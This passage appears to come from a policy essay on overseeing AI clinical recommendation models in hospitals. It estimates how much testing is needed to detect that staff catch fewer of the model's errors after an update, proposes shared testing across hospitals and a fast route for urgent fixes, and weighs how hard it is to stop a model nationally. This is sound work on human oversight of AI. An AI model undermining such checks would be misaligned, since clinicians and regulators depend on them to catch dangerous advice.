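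If teams caught 60% of wrong recommendations before the update, a hospital would need to test them on about 95 wrong recommendations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. If half the simulated cases contained an error and each case took five minutes, testing each version would take about 16 hours. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 64 hours. A large teaching hospital might manage the shorter test every month, but few hospitals could manage the longer one. Because errors would be far more common in the simulator than on a real shift, the results would be more useful for comparing versions than for estimating how many errors staff catch at work.

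Hospitals could share the cost by having a few of them test each version for the rest. A small hospital would then only need to check briefly whatever differed locally, such as having no pharmacist at night. This would miss some local problems, but it is more realistic than expecting every hospital to repeat the full test.

Keeping the old version for four weeks can also endanger patients, for example if the update corrects a dangerous error in drug doses. A certifier would need a faster route for urgent corrections, as aviation authorities have when they order airlines to fix an unsafe condition. Developers might then be tempted to describe ordinary updates as urgent.

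Stopping the model is also difficult, because the hospital can switch it off immediately but only for its own teams. If a doctor there nearly gives a fatal dose on the model's advice, hundreds of other hospitals may be using the same version and know nothing about the near miss. A national regulator could warn or stop them all, but it would probably hear about the problem late. A team that has relied on the model for a year may also have lost some of its skill at working without it, so whoever can switch it off needs to know how well the team performs on its own.
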